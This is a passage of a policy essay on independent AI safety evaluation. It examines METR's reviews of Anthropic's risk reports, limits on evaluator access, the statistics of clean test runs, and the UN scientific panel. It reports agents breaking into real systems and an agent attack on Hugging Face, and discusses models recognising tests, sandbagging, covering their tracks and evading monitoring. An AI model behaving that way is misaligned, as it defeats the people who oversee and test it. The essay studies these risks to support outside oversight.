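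The developers' warnings can also serve as advertising. Axios reported that in the week before Amodei's essay, OpenAI was showing off capabilities so striking that its own leaders spoke of artificial general intelligence. Quartz read Amodei's January essay as partly a "positioning statement". When Anthropic said in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the company meant it. He told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

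The timing of Anthropic's June warning gave sceptics more material. The company published it three days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public, and its latest fundraising round had valued it at $965 billion (The Irish Times, 2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a related point about September. Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow, and a slowdown is more comfortable for the company in the lead. It had also just had two profitable quarters and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

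People with nothing to sell had reached similar conclusions, which weakens the case for suspecting the developers' motives. On 4 September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on frontier companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). In July, more than 200 economists and prominent AI figures had urged action on economic disruption. Giansiracusa's doubt also became harder to sustain in September, when Amodei opened his company to outside evaluators without waiting for his rivals.

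Selection bias is another problem. People who expect AI to be a modest technology seldom take jobs at frontier companies, so a survey of those companies' staff would show high levels of both hope and fear even if the technology were ordinary. The staff may still be right, but a thousand signatures from them are weaker evidence than a thousand independent judgements.

Ministers also have limited time, and one who spends a year on the risk of AI escaping human control may not get round to a lender whose software refuses loans to people from certain neighbourhoods. BRICS leaders asked for independent audits of bias in 2025, but bias is not on Ramaphosa's list of dangers. Developers are likely to talk most about the risks of future systems, partly because they understand those best and partly because harms from products already on sale can lead to lawsuits. If the mechanism based its agenda on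 their warnings, it could neglect harms that people in BRICS countries already experience.

The dangers may still be real despite these objections. But the objections weaken the argument that governments should act because the builders say so, since the builders disagree about which action is needed and who should take it. In June Anthropic said that it would work with others on the means for a credible slowdown. A day earlier OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Ramaphosa would have had a stronger argument if he had said that the warnings justify finding out more. The evaluation mechanism he proposed fits that more modest conclusion quite well.

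### The November proposals and the charge of capture

Amodei and OpenAI set out more detailed plans on 30 November, eleven weeks after the summit. Ramaphosa could not have relied on them, but they show how the demand for outside checks was developing.

In his sequel, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for frontier companies with five elements:

- mandatory risk assessments;
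- testing and auditing;
- evaluators working inside the companies;
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement;
- measures to pace the frontier as a whole.

VandeHei and Allen reported that one speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government would also be able to block training or releases. Amodei still opposed a general pause, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The plan comes much closer than the September essay to the "government authority" that Ramaphosa mentioned, and it goes further than the BRICS mechanism, which would have no power to block anything.

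Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Before crossing each limit, a company would have to prove that its safeguards were good enough. The scheme would depend entirely on measurement, which could hardly be left to the companies themselves.

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The term usually describes a regulator that serves the industry it is supposed to control, but Sacks used it for an earlier stage, when large companies help write rules that they can afford to follow and their smaller competitors cannot. His argument is about fixed costs. If a full risk assessment and audit cost $20 million, a company with billions in revenue and one family of models could easily pay, but a firm that builds small custom models for hospitals or banks might have to close. The large company would then have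 fewer competitors, even if the rules made no one safer.

Sacks had been making similar arguments since September. On the day Ramaphosa spoke, he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily if they were worried, and to stop asking for exemptions from competition law "so you can form a cartel". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he preferred product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause, to a system of official approval. A few days later, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026), he suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. The liability argument deserves a proper answer, but the suggestion about Coxon is speculation about motive and, even if true, would not change what AI agents did in July.

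Writers on the left share Sacks's worry about capture, but they see it as a reason to keep companies from drafting the rules, while he sees it as a reason not to have them. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Karpf also asks whether the industry should police itself.

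Defenders of regulation have several replies, two of which conflict. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, noted that Amodei favoured lighter rules for small companies that are not at the frontier, which would deal with much of the fixed-cost problem. But safety advocates also warn that smaller models can be dangerous, especially when anyone can download and modify them, as VandeHei and Allen point out. Exempting small companies protects competition but does nothing about that risk. Reducing it by regulating them as well would prove Sacks partly right. A threshold based on what a model can do, rather than its maker's size, would be a better compromise, though it would require someone to measure what each model can do.

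Anthropic can also point to sacrifices. Amodei wrote in November that it had repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to stay true to its mission. It had recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks. A six-week delay matters in a fast-moving industry, though the leading company can absorb it more easily than any other.

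The public argument about regulatory capture has been largely American, but the BRICS leaders' 2025 warning about technical standards is a version of it in which whole countries could lose out. If governments agreed on expensive safety rules while American and Chinese companies held the lead, a Nigerian or Indonesian developer might never catch up. The investment Ramaphosa asked for would help, but it does not settle where China stands, since China belongs to BRICS and also has frontier companies to protect.

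### Why sceptics might want an evaluator too

If a company announces that its new model is too dangerous to release, an outside test can help both people who trust the company and people who suspect a publicity stunt. The first group wants to know whether the safeguards work, and the second wants to know whether the danger exists at all. If the model breaks into a well-defended network during the test, sceptics have evidence of the danger, and if it repeatedly fails, believers can worry a little less.

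Amodei also called outside evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, because a company that keeps its promise loses ground to one that cheats. Karpf and Noah can support outside scrutiny because they do not want to leave judgements about safety to the companies. Outside evaluation would help even with Sacks's preferred remedy, liability. A victim generally has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, and a published evaluation could be important evidence. Such evidence may soon matter in court, because European rules that take effect on 9 December 2026 extend strict liability to standalone software.

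This common ground depends on who the evaluator is. Sacks has already questioned METR's independence and would probably not trust a body that answered to China, Russia or Iran. A BRICS evaluator would still have one advantage over a firm that Anthropic or OpenAI invites in, because the companies would not choose it. If governments paid for the tests, small developers would also avoid the fixed costs that Sacks complains about.

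The proposed mechanism's disadvantage would be its limited access to AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators employee-like access, but on terms the companies accept. Amodei regards keeping authoritarian states from building powerful AI first as part of Anthropic's purpose, so he is unlikely to give that access to inspectors whom those states help appoint. Although South Africa cited him as an ally, Anthropic may be among the hardest companies for the mechanism to examine.

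## A worked case of outside evaluation: METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic would probably refuse access to a BRICS evaluator, but it has given access to METR, the organisation Amodei suggested for the job. On 20 October 2026, five weeks after Ramaphosa's speech, METR published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their makers' intentions. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the case for it was weak. The proposed mechanism would likely face the same difficulties as METR, probably with less help from the company.

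### Who METR is and who pays for it

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It began as a team inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organisation in 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. Its early work measured what agents can do on a computer. It now also studies whether agents might do things nobody intended, and whether anyone would notice.

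Nearly all of METR's money comes from donors, including foundations, individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute. It earns a little more from a contract to advise the European AI Office. By August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. METR has taken no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it does accept "significant free tokens" from the companies. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process, and developers charge for them, so the gift is valuable.

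Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client would normally have to step aside. Gyges also traced $10 million of METR's recent funding, through a RAND Corporation programme, to a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges admitted having no proof that anyone intended the money for METR from the start.

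METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands, so METR could never watch everything the company does. The more serious objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. METR's best defence is that it has criticised Anthropic in print several times and Anthropic has kept inviting it back. Even so, METR has a reason to be tactful because it depends on those invitations, and outsiders can't tell whether it has ever softened a finding as a result.

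### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out on 14 August, is 186 pages long and covers the company's models up to 15 July. The misalignment section deals mainly with Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model, "Model 2", that Anthropic was using only internally. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February, a change that a cybersecurity blogger pointed out in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

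The section consists of eight claims. Most concern what a model would need before it could cause a catastrophe: the ability to do serious harm unnoticed, an inclination to do it, and a way past the company's safeguards.

- **Ability.** Anthropic judged that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the skills needed to do harm without being caught.
- **Inclination.** It expected little harm from the faults it knew about. It considered it very unlikely that a model had severe hidden faults affecting all its behaviour, and expected little harm from hidden faults that appear only in particular circumstances.
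- **Safeguards.** It thought its monitoring and security would probably prevent a catastrophe from known faults or from faults that appear only sometimes. Against a model with hidden faults throughout, it called success only "somewhat likely".

The remaining claims are that Anthropic had considered the right threats and that there was little risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model.

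Anthropic supported "very unlikely" with four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training processes, a review of how it had trained the current models, and direct tests of their behaviour. It thought two of the four would each support only "somewhat unlikely" on their own. Several weak pieces of evidence can together make a strong case if they would fail for different reasons. But a model good at hiding its faults could pass the behaviour tests, and earlier versions could have passed them too, so the tests and the experience with earlier models might fail together.

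### What METR saw and what it concluded

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers ran no new tests for it and called it "relatively lightweight". In the terms used earlier, it was a fairly narrow audit of the developer's evidence. Anthropic had engaged the reviewers before it announced wider access for outside evaluators. It kept the right to cut any passage or block publication, but did neither. After hearing from the company, the reviewers made small changes to wording and method but did not alter their conclusions.

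METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to the company's safeguards or training. backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* explains that METR has elsewhere sorted such evidence into means, motive and opportunity. In October, METR was reassured about the means but much less sure about motive and opportunity.

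Jurkovic and colleagues also wrote that the report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. This matters more to a government than the agreement does, because a method that would return "low" regardless of the actual risk provides very little information.

METR (2026) had reached a similar split verdict in May on Anthropic's earlier claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because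 of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a key field. An evaluator that could only read documents would have had to reject the claim or take it on trust.

### What the public could not read

METR's reviewers saw material that Anthropic removed from the public version of its August report. Some of the removed examples led them to think that the company's monitoring of its own AI agents was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The terms of the review let Anthropic block METR from saying this publicly, but Anthropic allowed it.

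Anthropic gave METR much more access for its next assignment, a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR received a private version of the risk report and extensive unpublished data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

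The public saw less of the reasoning this time. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

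Anthropic's reason is plausible, since its rivals would want to know how it uses AI to speed up research. But the two cases suggest a tradeoff between how much an evaluator sees and how much it can publish. In October METR saw little and published everything it wrote, and in November it saw a great deal and could publish only a minority of the best evidence. The tradeoff would be harder for a BRICS evaluator, because some developers in member countries compete with Anthropic, and the company would expect anything it showed the evaluator to reach them.

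Ajeya Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that if evaluators enter a company and publish only a verdict, nobody can tell whether they investigated well. Publishing the evidence lets other scientists judge the evaluators and makes it harder for companies to hire friendly ones. The argument is even stronger for a body that answers to eleven governments, because many people who would immediately distrust its verdicts could still check its published data.

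### What an evaluator needs

An evaluator first needs a definition of harm specific enough to recognise. Cotra complains that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and "low" risk is a good example because it has no number attached. Ramaphosa's phrase about systems that people may find difficult to control is even vaguer. Testers could look for something like "the agent turns off its monitoring without permission, and no member of staff notices within a day".

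It also needs the company's internal records, because some failures are recorded nowhere else. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. The model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it to the open internet. The search missed one batch of transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff came across that batch in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth break-in in it. METR's request for the records had therefore exposed a gap before METR read any of them. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

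Skill matters more than numbers, at least for finding weaknesses. In March METR reported that one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI over three weeks. These results partly answer Gyges's point about METR's size, because they show that one or two people can find vulnerabilities in a monitoring system. Showing that a system has no vulnerabilities would take far more work.

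Few people have these skills, and frontier companies can pay them far more than a nonprofit or a ministry can. Computing power is also expensive. Some of the tests are now very long. In June, METR (2026) described agents completing programming tasks that would take a person weeks. To find out how hard such a task is, an evaluator may have to pay a programmer to do it first. METR relies on free tokens for part of its computing, and a BRICS body that wanted to avoid such dependence would have to budget for the full cost.

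Attackers will also be interested in any organisation that holds secrets about frontier AI. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from that spring. In March someone stole a digital key that METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A developer deciding whether to share an unreleased model would ask about such incidents early on.

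Finally, evaluations have to be repeated. The October review judged models as they stood on 15 July, more than three months earlier. METR had already published an evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, four weeks before the review appeared. The reviewers were reassured mainly because the models were not capable enough, which is also the reason most likely to stop being true. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had stopped being informative by August because the models did too well on them.

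### Levels of access

What an evaluator can establish depends on how much access the developer gives it. That access can range from an ordinary customer account to the model's inner workings and the records of how it was made.

| What the evaluator gets | What it can establish | What it still cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| The finished product, as customers use it | Whether the public version can do a dangerous task or misbehaves in ordinary use | What the model could do without its safeguards, and anything about unreleased models |
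| The model before release, with safeguards off and its written reasoning visible | The model's abilities more nearly at full strength, and some of its stated reasons for acting | Whether the written reasoning is complete, and how the company uses the model internally |
| Internal documents, logs and interviews with staff | Whether the company's evidence supports its claims, and what has already gone wrong | Anything the company failed to record or chose to leave out |
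| A desk inside the company and permission to attack its defences | Whether monitoring and security work in practice | Why the model behaves as it does |
| The model's weights and training records | What training rewarded, and whether the model's internal activity shows signs of deception or of recognising a test | Much of what the internal activity means, since researchers can interpret only part of it |

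An evaluator who has a model's weights (its trained parameters) can retrain the model to see whether hidden abilities emerge, or examine its internal activity while it works. Training records can help explain the model's behavior. If it cheats on tests, for example, the records may show that cheating earned higher scores during training.

A higher level of access doesn't always include the lower ones. Jurkovic and colleagues had confidential documents but no special access to the models for their review, so they could see problems with Anthropic's monitoring that no customer would find, but could not test a suspicion on Model 2. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its first review of an Anthropic risk report, drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026),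 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided both kinds of access, letting METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and see unpublished evidence. The companies could decide which of that evidence became public, but otherwise had no control over what METR wrote.

A BRICS evaluator could examine the weights of an open-weight DeepSeek model without seeing any training records. It would know only what Anthropic chose to publish about an internal model like Model 2.

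### What a run of clean trials proves

Suppose an evaluator has good access and is testing for a defined harm, such as an agent turning off its monitoring without permission. The evaluator gives the agent *n* separate tasks in which it could do this, and the agent never does. How rare must the behaviour be?

If the true rate of harmful acts per task is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually use the 95% upper bound, which is the highest rate at which such a run would still happen 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

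After 300 clean trials the bound is 3/300, or 1%. The result doesn't mean that the agent misbehaves 1% of the time, only that the trials can't rule it out. An agent with a true rate of 0.5% would get through all 300 without a slip about 22% of the time. The bound matters because developers run their agents on an enormous scale. If an agent handled a million such tasks a day, the trials would leave room for the following:

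| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the rate | Harmful acts per day that the trials can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 10 |

Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 trials with no misbehavior. If the agent misbehaves once, the evaluator needs about 474,000 trials to support the same claim. Someone also has to check what happened in each trial, and at two minutes per transcript, 300,000 would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. Evaluators therefore use software, often another AI model, to do most of the reading. If the software catches only 80% of harmful acts, 300,000 trials with none detected show only that the rate is below 1 in 80,000.

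The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Running ten scenarios 30,000 times each produces 300,000 results, but they mostly show how the model behaves in those ten scenarios. Even a very low rate may be too high if a single occurrence would be catastrophic, so evaluators also ask whether a model could cause the harm at all.

### When a model recognises the test

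None of this holds if a model can tell when it is being tested and behaves better when it can. Suppose an agent recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those. Then only one trial in ten shows how it acts when it thinks the situation is real. After 300,000 clean trials, the bound on its rate of misbehaviour in real use is 1 in 10,000, ten times weaker than the calculation suggested. If the agent recognises every test, the trials put no limit on that rate, however many the evaluator runs. The evaluator usually doesn't know what share of the tests the agent recognises.

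By 2026 there was good evidence that models recognise tests. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how their evaluation was scored, which makes sense only if they recognised that they were in one. METR had raised the problem in March as a possible weakness in Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to a machine-written summary by PulseAugur. Anthropic's August report listed as a limit of its argument that "evaluation awareness", the usual term for this, might be more common than the company believed.

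A model that recognises a test will not necessarily cheat on it, and many models may behave the same whether or not they recognise one. But the possibility that models recognise tests also affects METR's main reason for reassurance in October. A model could deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, and evaluators would then underestimate what it can do. Anthropic acknowledged that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it thought.

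Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, though this becomes harder as models get better at spotting artificial tests. With access to a model's weights, they can look for internal signs that it has recognised a test, and try suppressing those signs to see whether its behaviour changes. They can also study logs of agents' ordinary work, where there was no test to recognise. Those logs would probably be the most useful evidence a BRICS evaluator could ask for, but for closed models nearly all of them belong to the developers and their customers.

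## The UN scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the International AI Safety Report both review published research on AI and tell governments what it shows. Their work is broader but shallower than that of METR, which studies one company's private records at a time. The panel answers to no single government, and BRICS leaders promised in 2025 to help it start work. The report comes from a smaller group of countries. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, co-chairs the panel and chairs the report. BRICS would have little reason to pay for another body that did the same work.

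### What the UN panel may do

The idea for the panel came from an advisory body that Secretary-General António Guterres launched in 2023, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations. Governments accepted the idea in the Global Digital Compact, a September 2024 UN agreement, and the General Assembly created the panel by consensus on 26 August 2025.

The UN General Assembly founded the scientific panel in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution gives the panel's 40 members three-year terms. Their main duty is to write an annual report that summarises and analyses "existing research" on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. They may also publish briefs on particular subjects whenever they think it necessary.

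The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can point out that developers design their own safety tests but can't recommend a law to change that. The Assembly also limited the panel to civilian AI, which excludes military cyber operations. The resolution doesn't require any company or government to hand over anything.

The Assembly gave the panel no budget of its own either. UN staff support it "within existing resources", and anyone may contribute voluntarily as long as the contribution is public. By July 2026 the panel had thanked four donors, none of them a BRICS government: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

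### Forty members and a disputed vote

An open call for members in the autumn of 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the panel's *FAQ*. Guterres chose 40 people, about one in 65 applicants, and sent their names to the General Assembly. The Assembly had barred UN employees from the panel and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest.

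The Assembly had created the panel without a vote, but on 12 February 2026 the United States demanded a vote on its members. The US representative called the panel and the accompanying dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. Newsday reported that Russia, China and America's European allies voted in favour.

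The panel began with wide support but without the backing of the United States, where most frontier developers are based. Two Americans still sit on it because members serve in a personal capacity.

Ten of the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI come from BRICS countries, according to the panel's *Panel Members* list. China has two, and Indonesia and Saudi Arabia have none.

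| BRICS country | Member | Main post or field |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Teresa Ludermir | Federal University of Pernambuco |
| China | Haitao Song | AI innovation and policy |
| China | Jian Wang | Zhejiang Lab; founder of Alibaba Cloud |
| Egypt | Mennatallah El-Assady | ETH Zurich, Switzerland |
| Ethiopia | Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, Kenya |
| India | Balaraman Ravindran | Indian Institute of Technology Madras |
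| Iran | Hoda Heidari | Carnegie Mellon University, United States |
| Russia | Andrei Neznamov | Sberbank |
| South Africa | Vukosi Marivate | University of Pretoria |
| United Arab Emirates | Tuka Alhanai | New York University Abu Dhabi |

Eight members are from Africa. Three of them, the Egyptian, the Ethiopian and the South African, are in the table, and the other five are from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Nigeria, Senegal and Uganda. Four of the eight hold university posts in Europe or North America, so nationality is only a rough guide to where a member works.

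Marivate, the South African member, holds a chair in data science at Pretoria and co-founded Masakhane, a network of researchers who build language technology for African languages. The South African government publicly welcomed his nomination in *Government congratulates Professor Vukosi Marivate*. It therefore knew about the panel when Ramaphosa left it out of his speech in New Delhi.

### How independent the panel is

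On paper, the panel is well protected from government influence. Its members have promised not to take instructions from any government, and the UN cannot review or veto their findings. Ukraine abstained in February because it doubted the independence of one member, Neznamov, who has ties to Russian institutions, including the state-owned bank where he is a managing director.

The panel is less well protected from companies. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large US technology companies, which the membership list shows are Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. Google DeepMind and Meta train frontier models, so the panel isn't fully independent when it writes about either of them. The four are too few to dictate what a panel of 40 writes, but they might soften it.

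Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries, including South Africa, in UN negotiations on AI. He recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have a loose supervisory link to the panel and more say over nominations, and that richer countries fiercely opposed any such channel. Some BRICS governments may now hope their own mechanism will give them the influence they could not get at the UN. If it did, outsiders would have good reason to trust its findings less.

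### The July report

The panel first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. Bengio said at the launch that science cannot currently guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

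In the passage most useful to South Africa, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that developers largely design the safety tests of their own systems, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. Without independent assessment like that for medicines and aircraft, the panel wrote, assurance of AI safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". It called the institutions that could provide such assessments "embryonic".

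Ramaphosa made almost the same argument ten weeks later, with the same comparison to aviation and pharmaceuticals, but he relied on Amodei and others in the industry. The panel would have been a better authority because it has no shares to sell or competitive lead to protect, and because a South African helped write its report.

The report also has better evidence on some of Ramaphosa's seven dangers than the developers had offered. On employment, the panel compared the US data on young workers in occupations exposed to AI with Danish data that show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. It concluded that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. A South African minister could learn more from this comparison than from either study alone, though neither country has a labour market much like South Africa's.

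The panel described experiments in which a model tuned for persuasion shifted opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points. That is a very large effect, but it comes from a laboratory, where people have agreed to talk to the model and no rival campaign is responding. Studies also suggest that AI is reducing the expertise an attacker needs to use biological weapons, but the panel called the size of that risk "poorly understood".

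A BRICS evaluator could test for some of the problems the panel found. Models are more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English. In Tigrinya, which is spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has rendered "smallpox" as "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides". Testers in Addis Ababa could look for such errors in public products without asking any developer for access, and would probably do it better than testers in California.

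Other findings show that most BRICS members have little leverage. US institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025 and Chinese institutions produced 35, compared with 13 in the rest of the world. The panel suggested that coalitions of countries might have to pool money, data and computing power to develop AI at all. It also listed national and regional safety institutes among the ways to build governance capacity. Its mandate allows it to go little further towards endorsing a BRICS evaluator.

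Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the definition of AI in the panel's report. The panel describes machine systems that perceive, learn and act, and Salvaggio argues that this wording leaves out the people who design and train them. He has a point, since a regulator who copied the definition into a law would still have to say who is liable. But his criticism applies much less to the report as a whole, because elsewhere the panel says bluntly that private firms decide on training data, safeguards and release.

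### The brief on the Hugging Face attack

On 21 September, eight days after Ramaphosa's speech, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued its first thematic brief, on the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that researchers had long named three conditions for losing control of AI: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together in a real system.

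The panel offered two explanations for the attack. The simpler one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity, a problem companies know how to fix. The more worrying one is that agents can pick up unintended goals during training, then deliberately disobey safety rules and cover their tracks. If that is right, an agent may understand the next safeguards and plan around them. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned readers not to take the uncertainty as reassurance.

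It also defined loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer count on being able to "direct, constrain or stop" a system that acts on its own. Evaluators could build tests of people's ability to do each of these.

The panel published its brief two months after the incident, which is fast for a UN body, but it gave up some scrutiny to do so. It released the text as an advance unedited version, and Oweke notes that briefs get less scientific checking than annual reports. METR had already investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning in August, and the panel could not go much beyond what others had found because it has no right to demand OpenAI's logs and no laboratory in which to rerun the test.

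### How the findings reach governments

The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days where governments, companies, academics and campaigners discuss AI. The panel presents its report there. At the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, Guterres told delegates that "every country has a seat at the table" for the first time, according to a United Nations transcript.

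Delegates to the Dialogue have little power because they cannot adopt binding rules. The two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary of the discussion. At the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, they must also hold talks among governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. The results will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact later that year, when the General Assembly may also decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue.

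The Assembly included human oversight of AI and access to computing power in the Dialogue's original agenda, so the UN already has a forum for discussing two of Ramaphosa's four supports. South Africa could also take the evaluation proposal there in May. China will chair BRICS in the same year, and it would be easier to win support for the proposal at the BRICS summit if other countries had already backed it in New York.

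### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is older than the UN panel. Governments at the first global summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, asked for a shared account of the science. Bengio's team produced an interim version in 2024. Britain's technology department, DSIT, called that version a landmark of international collaboration. The first full edition followed in January 2025, before a summit in Paris, and the second in February 2026, before the one in New Delhi.

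More than 100 experts contribute to the International AI Safety Report. Writers led by its chair, Bengio, draft the chapters, outside specialists review them, and an advisory panel of government nominees comments on the drafts. The advisers cannot veto a finding because Bengio and the writers decide the final content. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, so the British government pays for much of the work but does not control the text.

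Thirty countries nominated advisers to the 2025 edition, including six BRICS members (Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates). Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries, so South Africa was not represented among the advisers, though it was on the UN panel a year later. For the 2026 edition, FoxxeLabs' online summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, counts 29 nations along with the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. The United States had nominated an adviser in 2025 but declined to back the new edition, as Bengio confirmed when it came out. The United States thus withheld support from both main scientific summaries within two weeks.

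The 2026 edition is narrower than the UN panel's report. It deals with general-purpose AI and mainly with its risks, and leaves out most of the material on health, schools and farming. Its main findings were:

- Capabilities were still rising quickly, because of new training techniques and because developers let models use more computing power while answering. Several systems had reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.
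- Testing before release had become less reliable, partly because models more often recognised that they were in a test.
- In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons.
- Policymakers faced an "evidence dilemma": if they act early they may choose the wrong measures, and if they wait for proof it may come too late.

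The UN panel borrowed heavily from the International AI Safety Report, citing the 2026 edition for the evidence dilemma and for a warning about developers who design their own tests. Because of this borrowing, and because Bengio led both efforts, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

### The climate comparison

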